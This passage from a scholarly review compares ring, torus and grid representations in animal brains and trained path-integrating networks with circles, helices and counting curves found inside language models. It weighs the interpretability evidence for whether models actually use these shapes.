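where g(t) is the list of their activities at step t and v(t) is the velocity. W contains the connections among the hidden units, and V the connections that bring in the velocity. The function φ often turns negative values into zero, as in the model of the fly's ring. A further layer converts g(t) into a reported position.

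The network can report position as a pair of coordinates or as a pattern of activity across several hundred simulated place cells, each with its own preferred location. Researchers choose this format, called the target code, before training begins. Whether grid cells emerged depended on this choice more than on almost any other.

### The claim that grids emerge from the task

Cueva and Wei (2018) reported in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* that networks trained to track position from velocity developed grid-like units and units that responded at borders or in parallel bands. The grid-like and border units appeared in an order consistent with studies of developing animals. In the same year, Banino and colleagues reported hexagonal patterns in a larger network and concluded that such patterns emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate.

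*A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) identified problems with both results. Cueva and Wei's grids were square, and Banino's units had no higher grid scores than maps of smoothed random noise. Banino's network also failed when the simulated animal walked beyond where a wall had been removed, because its units usually stayed at the values they had at the boundary.

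Sorscher and colleagues proposed a remedy, first presented in 2019, with two main parts. They prevented the hidden units' activity from going negative, and they gave the simulated place cells a centre-surround shape, with activity highest at the preferred spot and suppressed in a ring around it. When the place cells' activity formed broad bumps with no surround, the networks learned square grids. Adding the surround made the patterns irregular, and then preventing negative activity made them hexagonal. A penalty on strong connections also helped the network keep tracking position beyond the walls of the training box.

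The same sequence appeared in three kinds of network. One received no velocity input and did no path integration, so that task could not have caused its hexagonal patterns.

### Why the target code matters

Sorscher and colleagues explain the patterns by treating each simulated place cell's bump as a sum of waves of different wavelengths. Hidden units tend to adopt the waves that are strongest in the target code. For a bump of width σ with a surround twice as wide, the strength of a wave of length λ is

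P(λ) = [C(σ) − R C(2σ)]², with C(s) = exp(−2π²s²/λ²)

where R is the volume of the surround divided by the volume of the centre. When σ is 12 centimetres, a width that these studies often use, the strengths are:

| Pattern across the floor | No surround (R = 0) | Equal volumes (R = 1) | Equal heights (R = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1.00 | 0.00 | 9.00 |
| Wave of 150 cm | 0.78 | 0.08 | 2.35 |
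| Wave of 80 cm | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Wave of 40 cm | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Only the code with equal volumes favours a repeating pattern over a flat one, and its strongest wave has a wavelength of about 78 centimetres. Requiring activity to be non-negative then favours three equally strong waves at 60° to one another, which add up to a hexagonal grid. The calculation does not include velocity or the network's recurrent connections.

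### The no-free-lunch dispute

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the architecture, the target code and many other settings. Most learned to estimate position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed grid-like units, even under a lenient test that required only one unit's grid score to exceed a threshold. The search concentrated on settings close to those that had already produced grids, so a broader search would probably have found grids in an even smaller share of networks.

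| Target code | Grid-like units |
|---|---|
| Coordinates, whether Cartesian or polar | None |
| Bumps without a surround | None |
| Centre and surround of equal height | None |
| Centre and surround with heights in the range the theory allows | Rare: 1 run in 1,086 did better than the usual centre-surround code |
| Centre and surround made with softmax functions | Yes, but modest changes in width could remove them |
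| The same, but with varied widths and several fields per cell | None |

A softmax rescales a set of values to add up to one, which gives the centre and the surround roughly equal volumes. Schaeffer and colleagues found that earlier papers described a code whose centre and surround had equal heights, and that the software for those papers used softmaxes instead. In the single successful run out of 1,086, the centre was about 3.6 times as high as the surround, close to the factor of 4 that makes the volumes equal. Two more runs with the same settings but different random starting values failed.

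The code with varied widths and several fields most resembles real place cells, and networks trained on it tracked position just as accurately. The networks that did form grids almost always formed only one module, whose spacing depended on the width of the bumps, so they cannot be used to predict the ratio between the spacings of successive modules.

Sorscher and colleagues replied later in 2022. *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), a rejoinder by their critics Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, summarises the reply. According to this rejoinder, Sorscher's team understood the criticism as an accusation of undisclosed fine-tuning. They answered that their theory already predicted when grids would and would not appear, that the softmax code was robust to changes in width, and that bumps without a surround could produce grids with suitable settings.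 They released software to demonstrate the last point.

The rejoinder disputes each answer. The reply had tested widths from 11 to 13 centimetres, but across the range from 8 to 20, grids appeared at some widths and not at others. The new software used a more elaborate network that randomly switched off half the units in one layer during training. This network produced square grids, which disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched off fewer units, although it tracked position as well as before. They add that their complaint was always about choosing an implausible target code that produces grids and then crediting the grids to path integration, not about fine-tuning as such.

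The two sides agree on more than the tone of their debate suggests, because Sorscher's own theory makes grid formation depend on the target code. Sorscher and colleagues call centre-surround outputs essential in a short summary on the first page of their 2023 paper, although the highlights above it mention only path integration and non-negative firing. The evidence clearly favours the critics' narrower claim that path integration is not enough to produce grids.

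Dorrell and Whittington (2026) point out in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* that needing special settings does not by itself rule these models out, because the brain might happen to use those settings. They consider it a more serious problem that centre-surround curves fit real place cells less well than plain bumps do.

### What path integration adds

Dorrell and Whittington's review finds a more limited role for path integration. Models that only have to encode position can produce hexagonal maps, but these fall into two groups whose axes differ by 30°, whereas the maps in a real module share the same axes. When the models also have to path integrate, the axes of their maps align.

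Shared axes are a poor choice for encoding position alone, because if one cell's pattern repeats between two places, every other cell in the module also responds the same way at both. But they make path integration much easier. If every cell has the same pattern, shifted in position, one step north always moves activity from a given cell to the same neighbour, whichever of the cell's firing fields the animal is in. A network of cells with irregular fields would have to learn a separate rule for each combination of active cells.

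Dorrell and Whittington also calculated the best code for a small number of neurons under different demands. A linear readout of position adds up the neurons' activities with fixed weights, while a nonlinear one can respond to particular combinations of neurons.

| Readout of position | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells with one field | One grid module |
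| Nonlinear | Place cells with many irregular fields | Several grid modules |

With more neurons than positions, ordinary place cells are best in every case, so the table's results depend on a shortage of neurons as well as on the task. They know of only two models that develop several modules without having them built in. These are their own model and one from Schaeffer's group, which uses the same measure of how well the code separates positions. The critics have therefore also obtained grids by training, after adding demands that they think the brain has independent reasons to meet.

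Other studies impose different constraints. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) requires hidden activity to change in proportion to the length of a short step, by the same factor in every direction, and reports that this is crucial for hexagonal patterns. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) obtains both cell types in one network, though place cells dominate under some settings. The network is trained to predict its next sensory observation from movement signals and distorted earlier observations, and each unit can only excite or only inhibit others, as is typical of real neurons.

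*Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) still describes grids as a solution that a network must learn when it has to predict its sensory state efficiently. That may hold for its network, but *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* describes a network that path integrates without grid cells. It concludes that other spatial cells can also support path integration, and does not rule out that the brain uses grid cells for it.

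### A torus without grid cells

Even in a network with grid-like units, other units may do the path integration. In *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells* (2023), Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues trained Sorscher's network in three environments that differed only in where the simulated place cells fired, then grouped its 4,096 hidden units by activity and looked for a torus.

The joint activity of 604 units formed a torus, which persisted in all three environments. Most of these units had maps with parallel bands instead of hexagons. A band unit's activity depends on one angle, the phase across its bands, so units with bands in two directions provide the two angles of a torus. Only 56 of the 604 were also among the 604 units with the highest grid scores, fewer than the roughly 89 expected by chance. The units with high grid scores did not form a torus or any other simple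 shape.

Schøyen and colleagues then disabled units by setting all their incoming connections to zero:

| Units disabled | Effect on the torus | Effect on tracking position |
|---|---|---|
| Random units | Still intact after 200 | Error rose slowly |
| Units with high grid scores | Not reported | About the same as for random units |
| Toroidal units | One hole weaker after 50, torus gone after 200 | Error rose much faster, and tracking almost failed once the torus broke |

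This is a more direct test of the torus than anyone has managed in rats. It also separates having a hexagonal map from helping to form the torus, which in the brain are properties of the same cells. In this network, the shape of the population's activity was a much better guide to which units mattered than the appearance of single-unit maps. But disabling toroidal units removes both the torus and whatever else those units do, so the experiment does not prove that the network needs the shape itself. The result also may not be general, because the network used Sorscher's settings, had one module and coped poorly with ten or more environments.

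*Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, by Chu and colleagues, gives grid units a larger role. They cut connections between groups of units and found that velocity signals reach the band units first. Band and grid units then track position together, and the grid units pass on the result. Schøyen and colleagues also suspect that grid units help convert hidden activity into place-cell activity.

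Neither account matches the evidence from rodents, where direction-tuned grid cells seem to move the activity by a copy-and-offset mechanism. According to Dorrell and Whittington, no one has yet reported a trained network that uses this mechanism.

### Spatial cells in networks that recognise objects

In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love moved a simulated animal around a virtual room and fed its views into networks built to recognise objects, none of which had been trained on a spatial task. Many units met common criteria for place cells, head-direction cells or border cells, as did units in networks whose connections were still random.

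Luo and colleagues also trained linear decoders to recover the animal's location, its direction and its distance from the nearest wall. Leaving out the units with the strongest spatial tuning made little difference to decoding, and no more than leaving out the same number of units at random. They conclude that such cell types may be inevitable in complex systems and unnecessary for spatial knowledge.

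The first half of this conclusion is better supported than the second. Each time the researchers left units out, they trained a new decoder on the rest. This shows that information about location is widespread, but a brain whose place cells stopped working would not automatically get a new decoder. Schøyen's team instead disabled units in a network that was already doing a task, which tests whether the network depends on them. A reviewer for the journal eLife made the related point that decoding a position is not the same as navigating.

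The reviewers also noted that the study reported no grid cells, and that its head-direction units seemed to respond to particular visual features. Real head-direction cells keep working in the dark, and their preferred directions rotate together when a landmark moves. Units that each respond to their own part of the view would not do this. Luo and colleagues answered that they were offering a null hypothesis, not a model of the brain. As a null hypothesis, their result is useful because it shows that passing a tuning criterion is weak evidence that a cell has a spatial function. It does not undermine the evidence from coordination among head-direction cells.

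### From a trained network to the content of grid cells

The argument from these networks to the brain can be set out as follows:

1. Researchers train a network to track position.
2. The network develops units that resemble grid cells.
3. The task explains why it develops them.
4. The brain has grid cells for the same reason.
5. So the brain's grid cells represent position.

Researchers who train a network to track position also train it to produce a particular target code, often with limits on its activity or connections. These additions may be responsible for any grid cells that appear.

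Whether the units resemble grid cells depends on the measure. A unit can get a high grid score from a triangular map that does not repeat. Aran Nayebi and colleagues used a broader test, predicting recordings from the mouse entorhinal cortex with weighted sums of a network's units. Their networks predicted a mouse's cells almost as well as other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the networks' activity varies in many dimensions, which gives the weighted sums more patterns to work with. They measure the effective number of dimensions as

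D = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. Four equal variances give a D of 4, while variances of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give only 1.6. Networks with a higher D predicted the mouse data better. This is only a correlation, but other groups have found the same trend for vision in macaques and hearing in humans. A network could therefore predict the recordings well without working like the mouse's brain.

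The claim that the task explains the grids is the weakest part of the argument. Thousands of networks learned the task without developing grids, and a network that wasn't trained on the task learned hexagons from the target code. The evidence is stronger for the alignment of the axes, which appears when researchers add path integration to a model. Comparing the model with and without path integration supports the claim that it causes the alignment in these models, which resemblance alone could not do.

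Extending the explanation to the brain requires another assumption, because different objectives can lead to the same solution and one objective can have several solutions. The brain also seems to use velocity signals differently from the trained networks. Animal experiments provide better support that doesn't depend on the networks. For example, mice became worse at path integration when a genetic deletion disrupted their grid cells.

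Even if grid cells exist for path integration, it does not follow that they represent the animal's position, because a path integrator could instead represent a displacement or a running total of movement signals. Suppose a trained network receives velocities that are 5% too low. When the simulated animal has walked 2 metres, the network outputs 1.9 metres. This is the correct sum of its inputs, but it is 10 centimetres off if it represents position. We can call it an error because the researchers trained the output to match the true position. Nobody specified a target for the rat's brain, so we have to work out what would count as an error there from the rat's behaviour and history.

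## Circles and helices in language models

Language models learn by predicting how a text continues. Their internal activity contains a circle for the days of the week, another for the months, and a helix for numbers, although nobody programs in the fact that the week repeats or that numbers come in order. The weekday circle is the best studied of these shapes, but researchers disagree about whether it is a continuous ring and whether models use its shape to answer questions about dates.

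### Layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most language models are transformers, networks that process the tokens in a series of layers. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe this with an equation that amounts to

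h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where h(i, l) is the list for token i after layer l. The term a(i, l) comes from the layer's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. The term m(i, l) comes from a small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, compare the residual stream to a table in a jury room, where each day's jurors leave notes for the next day's.

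GPT-J, one of the models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied, produces a list of 4,096 numbers for each token at each layer. Like the firing rates of a population of neurons, these numbers define a point, called an activation, in a space with one axis per number. A circle can be present in the activations at one token or layer and absent at another.

### Finding the weekday circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models represent some concepts as circles. Many researchers had assumed that a model represents each concept by a single direction in activation space. The team used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary directions that pointed in similar ways, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time,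 and examined the shapes. In GPT-2, the activations rebuilt from three of the 1,000 groups formed circles, one each for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, although it has both circles, so having a circle does not mean a model can calculate with it.

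The main experiment changed the activation at the token for the day:

1. *Find the circle.* Within the five principal components of the activations, find the plane in which the seven days come closest to a regular circle, with 360°/7, or about 51°, between neighbours.
2. *Move the point.* While the model processes "Two days from Monday is", replace its position in this plane with the point for another day, such as Thursday.
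3. *Remove other clues.* Set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions.
4. *Compare the answers.* Check whether the model now favours Saturday over Wednesday.

Engels and colleagues found that, in early layers, changing only an activation's position on the circle for days of the week changed the model's answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and concluded that the angle encodes the day.

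The plane therefore carries information about which day the question starts from. But the main experiment used only seven points, and later layers might treat them as separate labels. If so, the experiment would have worked just as well with the days in a scrambled order.

Engels and colleagues noticed that the activations for the days of the week formed clusters with nothing between them. To see whether other inputs would fall in the gaps, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early phrases moved the activation towards the previous day and the late ones towards the next. They took this as evidence that the circle reflects a continuous notion of time, but they only plotted the activations and did not test whether the model used the shifts.

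### How word statistics produce a circle

A model could have a weekday or month circle without ever needing to calculate with dates. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace such circles to how often words occur near each other. They start with word embeddings, simple models that give each word one fixed list of numbers and learn only from pairs of words. The association between words i and j is

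M(i, j) = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that the two words occur close together, and PᵢPⱼ is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. M is positive for words that occur together more often than chance. With enough dimensions, training gives the words positions whose dot products reproduce M.

The association M between two months depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the calendar, so January and March have about the same association as June and August. Karkada and colleagues prove that the principal components of the months' positions must then be cosine and sine waves that complete a whole number of cycles in a year.

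Suppose, for example, that a month's association with itself is 1 and that the association falls by 40% with each month of separation, counting the shorter way round the calendar. The differences among the twelve months then divide among the waves as follows:

| Cycles per year | Share of the variation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 4 | 8% |
| 5 | 7% |
| 6 | 3% |

The slowest wave has the largest share, and its cosine and sine place the months on a circle in calendar order. The faster waves bend this circle into further dimensions, and researchers call these bends ripples. A sequence with a beginning and an end, such as the years of a century, gives an open curve instead. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in large language models.

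The month circle can form even if months do not occur near each other. Karkada and colleagues set all the associations between months to zero in a table of 25,000 words from Wikipedia, and the embeddings still formed a circle in the right order. (They left May out of the plot because "may" is also a common verb.) The circle remained because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse, so each month's associations with such words indicate its place in the year. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

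Other research supports this. According to Karkada and colleagues, Prieto and colleagues (2026) observed cyclic correlations between months in Wikipedia, and found that small networks trained to compress such data learn circles by approximating principal components analysis. Modell and colleagues (2025) found closed, rippled curves for colours and for dates of the year in language models, and related the geometry of activations to the structure of the concept. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and derives a circle of fifths from how musical chords occur together.

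Word embeddings learn circles even though they have no later layers that could use them, so finding a circle in a language model is weak evidence that the model calculates with it. But later layers can still use a shape that comes from word statistics. The proofs also apply only to word embeddings, while a language model adjusts its activations to the context. For instance, when a sentence makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer, which the theory does not explain.

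### A continuous ring or seven states

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations at layer 28 for each correct answer and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. Such a curve always contains points between the averages, whether or not they represent anything in the model. The researchers tested these points by steering, which means deliberately changing the activation and observing the output.

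They then moved the activation from one day to another in 50 small steps. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer changed smoothly from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and then Thursday. Along a straight line, which cuts across the inside of the ring, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. The outputs along the curve were also about 2.8 times closer than those along the line to what the model produces without steering, on average across tasks with weekdays, months, letters and ages.

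Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards from the output, choosing a smooth sequence of answer probabilities and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the resulting path followed the fitted curve better than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42. This is good evidence that the curve is a better guide for controlling the answer. However, the answers in these tasks are themselves days, months, letters or ages, and the researchers already knew the right order. They also acknowledge that they controlled the output directly, not an intermediate quantity that the model uses to reach its answer.

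Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, steered the same model at a much earlier layer, layer 2, using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." Equal steps around the ring now had very unequal effects. The output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days, so a graph of the cumulative change looked like a staircase.

They also measured how strongly a tiny change in any direction at layer 2 affects the activation at layer 28. This sensitivity had seven low points around the ring, one at each day. The regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes. In earlier studies, activations from ordinary text tended to lie in regions of low sensitivity. The pattern therefore suggests that the model has seven states for the days and that ordinary text rarely puts it between them.

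If the gaps did represent something, some kind of text should produce activations there. Gupta and colleagues tried three:

| What the gaps might represent | Text they used | What happened to the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | Sentences with one of 22 clock times and a day | Its angle shifted by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44–60° apart |
| Uncertainty between two days | "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." | It moved towards the centre along one day's spoke, not round the ring |
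| Anything else that ordinary writing expresses | 32,799 excerpts from web pages, each ending in a day | It fell into seven clusters once they removed the context's shared effect on all seven days |

The small shifts for clock times went in the direction Engels and colleagues had reported, towards the previous day for early hours and the next day for late ones. But phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size, and 99.8% of the variation with clock time lay outside the plane of the ring.

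Gupta and colleagues got clearer evidence by intervening on the model's activations. They used sentences that break off before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and moved the activation for the day up to halfway towards the next or previous day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A change of the same size in a direction outside the ring, taken from the difference between late and early phrases, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore has activity that affects the predicted hour, but that activity does not include position on the weekday ring.

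### Why early and late steering disagree

The smooth changes at layer 28 and the steps at layer 2 are compatible because more processing follows layer 2. Few layers come after layer 28, so a mixture of two days in the activation carries over fairly directly to the output. After layer 2, nearly the whole network can still enlarge some differences and suppress others.

As an illustration, suppose that an activation between Monday and Tuesday gives certain odds of Tuesday, and that each layer squares those odds. An activation that favours Tuesday by 60 to 40, for example, has odds of 1.5, which become 2.25 after one layer. The probability of Tuesday then changes like this:

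| Tuesday at the start | After one layer | After four layers |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31% | 0.2% |
| 45% | 40% | 4% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 60% | 96% |
| 60% | 69% | 99.8% |

The change is still gradual after one layer but becomes a step after four. Real layers need not follow this rule, but Gupta and colleagues found that the contrast between the days and the gaps grows from layer to layer. They also repeated the early steering with Wurgaft's questions and again found steps, so the difference in prompts does not explain the disagreement.

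The smooth result at layer 28 is therefore weak evidence for a continuous ring. A point between Friday and Saturday at that layer may just give each answer some probability, without representing any time between the two days. Steering at an early layer is a better test of what the model can represent, because later layers can still use the intermediate value.

The case for seven states also has weaknesses. Part of the sensitivity pattern comes from the model's tendency to output the names of days. When Gupta and colleagues excluded those names from the output, the pattern weakened but did not disappear. They also say that nobody yet knows what causes regions of low sensitivity, or whether such regions reliably mark natural activations. The results for clock times and uncertainty do not depend on low sensitivity marking natural activations, so they are the stronger part of the argument.

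Days of the week are also discrete to begin with, because English has seven names for them and none for points in between. A concept with many intermediate values, such as colour, may produce a different result, but Gupta and colleagues have not tested one. They do not dismiss the circular arrangement of the days as spurious.

### Adding months in base ten

A circle of seven or twelve points could still be useful for arithmetic. To find the day three days after Friday, a model could rotate Friday's point by three sevenths of a circle. Language models do seem to add ordinary numbers with the help of circles, but of different sizes. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent a number a by combining a straight line with several circles:

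a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

With only one circle, this would be an ordinary helix. The circle with period 10 tracks the last digit, and the circle with period 2 tracks whether the number is odd or even. Replacing GPT-J's activation for a number with the fitted helix restored most of the correct answer in addition, and worked better than a fit with the same number of principal components. The helix did worse than principal components on three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so it is probably not the whole representation. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the model adds a and b by rotating their helices to produce the helix for a + b, but they could not isolate the step that does this.

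Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked whether Llama-3.1-8B uses the month and weekday circles in a similar way. They gave it questions about months ("what month is six months after August?"), weekdays, hours and plain sums. They then searched for a small set of directions in the residual stream along which copying the activation from one question to another changes the answer predictably. For example, if the directions carry the starting month, copying from "six months after October" to "two months after April" should make the model answer December.

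For the calendar and clock questions, the starting value and the number of steps were separately available, with over 95% accuracy, at the final token just before layer 18's MLP. Just after it, the researchers could no longer change the starting value cleanly, but they could change the answer. Plain addition also happened mainly at this layer. But the researchers could not reliably find the circle for the answer at the final token until layers 22 to 25.

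The model seems to add ordinary numbers and then convert the result to a month. For six months after August, it calculates 6 + 8 = 14 and converts 14 to February. The table shows why this differs from rotating a point around the month circle. Each angle in the table is 360° times the sum, divided by the circle's period, with whole turns removed.

| Sum | Month | Period 12 | Period 10 | Period 5 |
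|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | March | 90° | 108° | 216° |
| 15 | March | 90° | 180° | 0° |
| 14 | February | 60° | 144° | 288° |

On a month circle, 3 and 15 are the same point, so later layers could not distinguish them, but they are different points on the circles for ordinary numbers. When Feucht and colleagues copied activity from month questions into plain sums, the model gave different numbers for 3 and 15 and never answered with a month. In over 60% of cases, it gave the expected sum or that sum plus 100. In the other direction, copying activity from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer February about as reliably as it answers such questions normally.

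Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of its neurons. The model uses 15 of them for the weekday questions and 16 for the month questions. The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group calculates the sum modulo its own period, much as grid modules with different spacings each update their own remainder. Switching off all 28 reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%.

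This is consistent with the earlier interventions. Engels and colleagues changed the starting day at its own token, where Feucht and colleagues also found the circle. Information about the day then moves to the final token, where the model does the addition on other circles. So the weekday circle can help specify the question even if the model doesn't use it to compute the answer.

Feucht and colleagues tested only one model, and only on questions that count forwards, not on ones such as "four months before July". They do not know how the model turns 14 into February. They may also have missed neurons with long periods, since the 28 neurons they found do worst on sums of two large numbers. They had to make the number circles ten times their usual size to steer the answers by changing the circles alone, so other activity probably contributes.

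### Counting characters in a line

The way Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines of text provides much better evidence that a model uses the shape of a curve. Old emails, legal rulings and source code often have lines of limited width. To predict where such a line ends, a model has to track how many characters the line already contains, although it receives only tokens. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which made the model, studied how it does this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They prepared texts with line widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model could predict the line breaks for every width.

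Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a single twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. Ten features from a learned dictionary were each active over a different stretch of the curve. They compare these features to place cells. Ordinary text produces every count along the curve, so unlike the weekday ring, it has no large gaps for the researchers to fill in.

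The model's calculation has four parts:

1. *Count the characters.* Attention heads in the first layers combine the lengths of the tokens into a position on the curve.
2. *Find the width.* At each line break, the model stores the length of the line that has just ended, on a second curve.
3. *Compare the two.* Other attention heads work out how many characters remain.
4. *Check the next word.* If the word the model is about to produce is too long for the remaining space, it predicts a line break instead.

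The third part depends directly on the shape of the curves. An attention head compares the current token with earlier ones by taking dot products. The heads that detect the end of a line first rotate one curve relative to the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

In a simplified picture, each character moves a point 2° around a circle, and a head turns the count forward by 20°. For a count of 40 and a width of 50, the match is cos(80° + 20° − 100°) = 1, the highest possible value. It is also 1 for a count of 70 and a width of 80, because ten characters remain in both cases. If the model stored the count and width as single numbers, multiplying them would give 2,000 in the first case and 5,600 in the second, and the product would not peak when ten characters remain. The curved shape therefore lets one head detect when a line of any width is about to end.

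The real curves behave much like this. Before the rotation, the directions for a count and the same width have a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. After it, the directions for a count and a slightly larger width have a similarity close to 1. The output of a single head would still not distinguish some distances, such as 5 and 17 characters remaining. Gurnee and colleagues found that several heads rotate the curves by different amounts, and that their combined output distinguishes all the distances that matter. For the fourth part, the model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

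Gurnee and colleagues tested the model's character count by changing it. In one example, the lines are 50 characters wide and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, but only eight remain, so the model breaks the line. The researchers could change whether the model broke the line, without changing the text, by replacing the activity for 42 with the average activity for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough. Removing those dimensions greatly worsened the model's predictions at line breaks but had little effect elsewhere.

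The model can also miscount without interference from researchers. Gurnee and colleagues found character sequences, which they call visual illusions, that disrupt the attention heads involved in counting. The resulting miscount is plausibly a misrepresentation, because the text has a definite number of characters and the model uses its estimate of that number to decide where to break the line.

This detailed explanation covers only one model and a quantity that researchers can count exactly. Gurnee and colleagues expect the method to be much harder to apply to concepts that have no obvious scale. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up with other models, reports that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks. Even in Claude 3.5 Haiku, decoders applied to the early layers miss the true count by about five characters, so a single position on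 the curve may represent a short range of counts.

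## Which justifications carry over to artificial networks

Researchers defend their readings of the fly's ring and of Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count in much the same way, by showing that when they changed the activity, the behaviour changed to match. Other evidence from the fly, such as the activity bump that persists in darkness, has no obvious counterpart in a language model. We therefore have to consider each reason for assigning content separately.

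In the table, "anchoring" is whatever ties particular states to particular directions, places or days. "Error and correction" covers mistakes in behaviour that match mistakes in the activity, as well as any process that corrects the activity. The last column is about the weekday and month circles.

| Ground | Fly ring | Rodent ring | Grid torus | Trained path integrators | Language-model circles |
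|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariation | With heading | With head direction | With position, but each state fits many places | With simulated position | With the day or month named in the text |
| Matching structure | Good | Good: equal turns cover equal lengths | Matches a repeating tile, not the whole floor | In some networks | Right order, but gaps between the days |
| Self-sustaining dynamics | Strong: a bump made by laser persists | Probable: the ring persists in sleep | Probable: the torus usually persists in sleep | In some networks | None within a forward pass |
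| Anchoring | Learned from landmarks | Learned from landmarks | Visible cues and task objects | Starting position supplied; walls help in some | Through words only |
| Error and correction | Landmarks move the bump | Errors match homing errors; landmarks correct them | Drift predicts homing direction | Training target defines errors in the output | Wrong answers, with no known link to the circle |
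| Causal use | Moving the bump changes turning | Disrupting an input disrupts homing | Mostly correlational | Disabling toroidal units ruins tracking | Affects answers, but addition uses other circles |
| Selected function | Likely | Likely | Likely, for path integration | Chosen by researchers, for the output | Predicting text; the circle's part is unclear |

Facchin, in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, separates why a state represents anything at all from why it represents one thing rather than another. Of these grounds, causal use bears mainly on whether a ring represents anything, and anchoring mainly on what it represents. A case can therefore be strong on several grounds and still leave open what the ring represents.

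### Doubtful entries for trained path integrators

Whether a trained path integrator has self-sustaining dynamics depends on the network. *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) looked for slow points, which are states that hardly change when left alone. In one network, PosNet, these points formed a surface on which nearby points corresponded to nearby positions. Another, MemNet, had only four separate resting states for its memory of landmarks, with no spatial layout.

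A decoder also read position from PosNet's surface more accurately when the simulated agent met a wall, so walls can partly anchor a trained network's representation of position, as landmarks do for a rat. Researchers give the networks in the grid-cell dispute their starting position, which is a weaker kind of anchoring.

The researchers chose the task and set a target for the output, which makes selected function look like the strongest entry in this column. They set no target for the hidden torus, so it has a function only if it helps produce the output. The best evidence that it does is that tracking almost failed when researchers disabled the units that formed it.

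### Whether content needs an attractor

An attractor explains how a rat's head-direction ring can hold a direction without input and why small disturbances fade. Neither property is obviously necessary for content, since a smudged letter on a page does not repair itself but still means something as long as people can read it.

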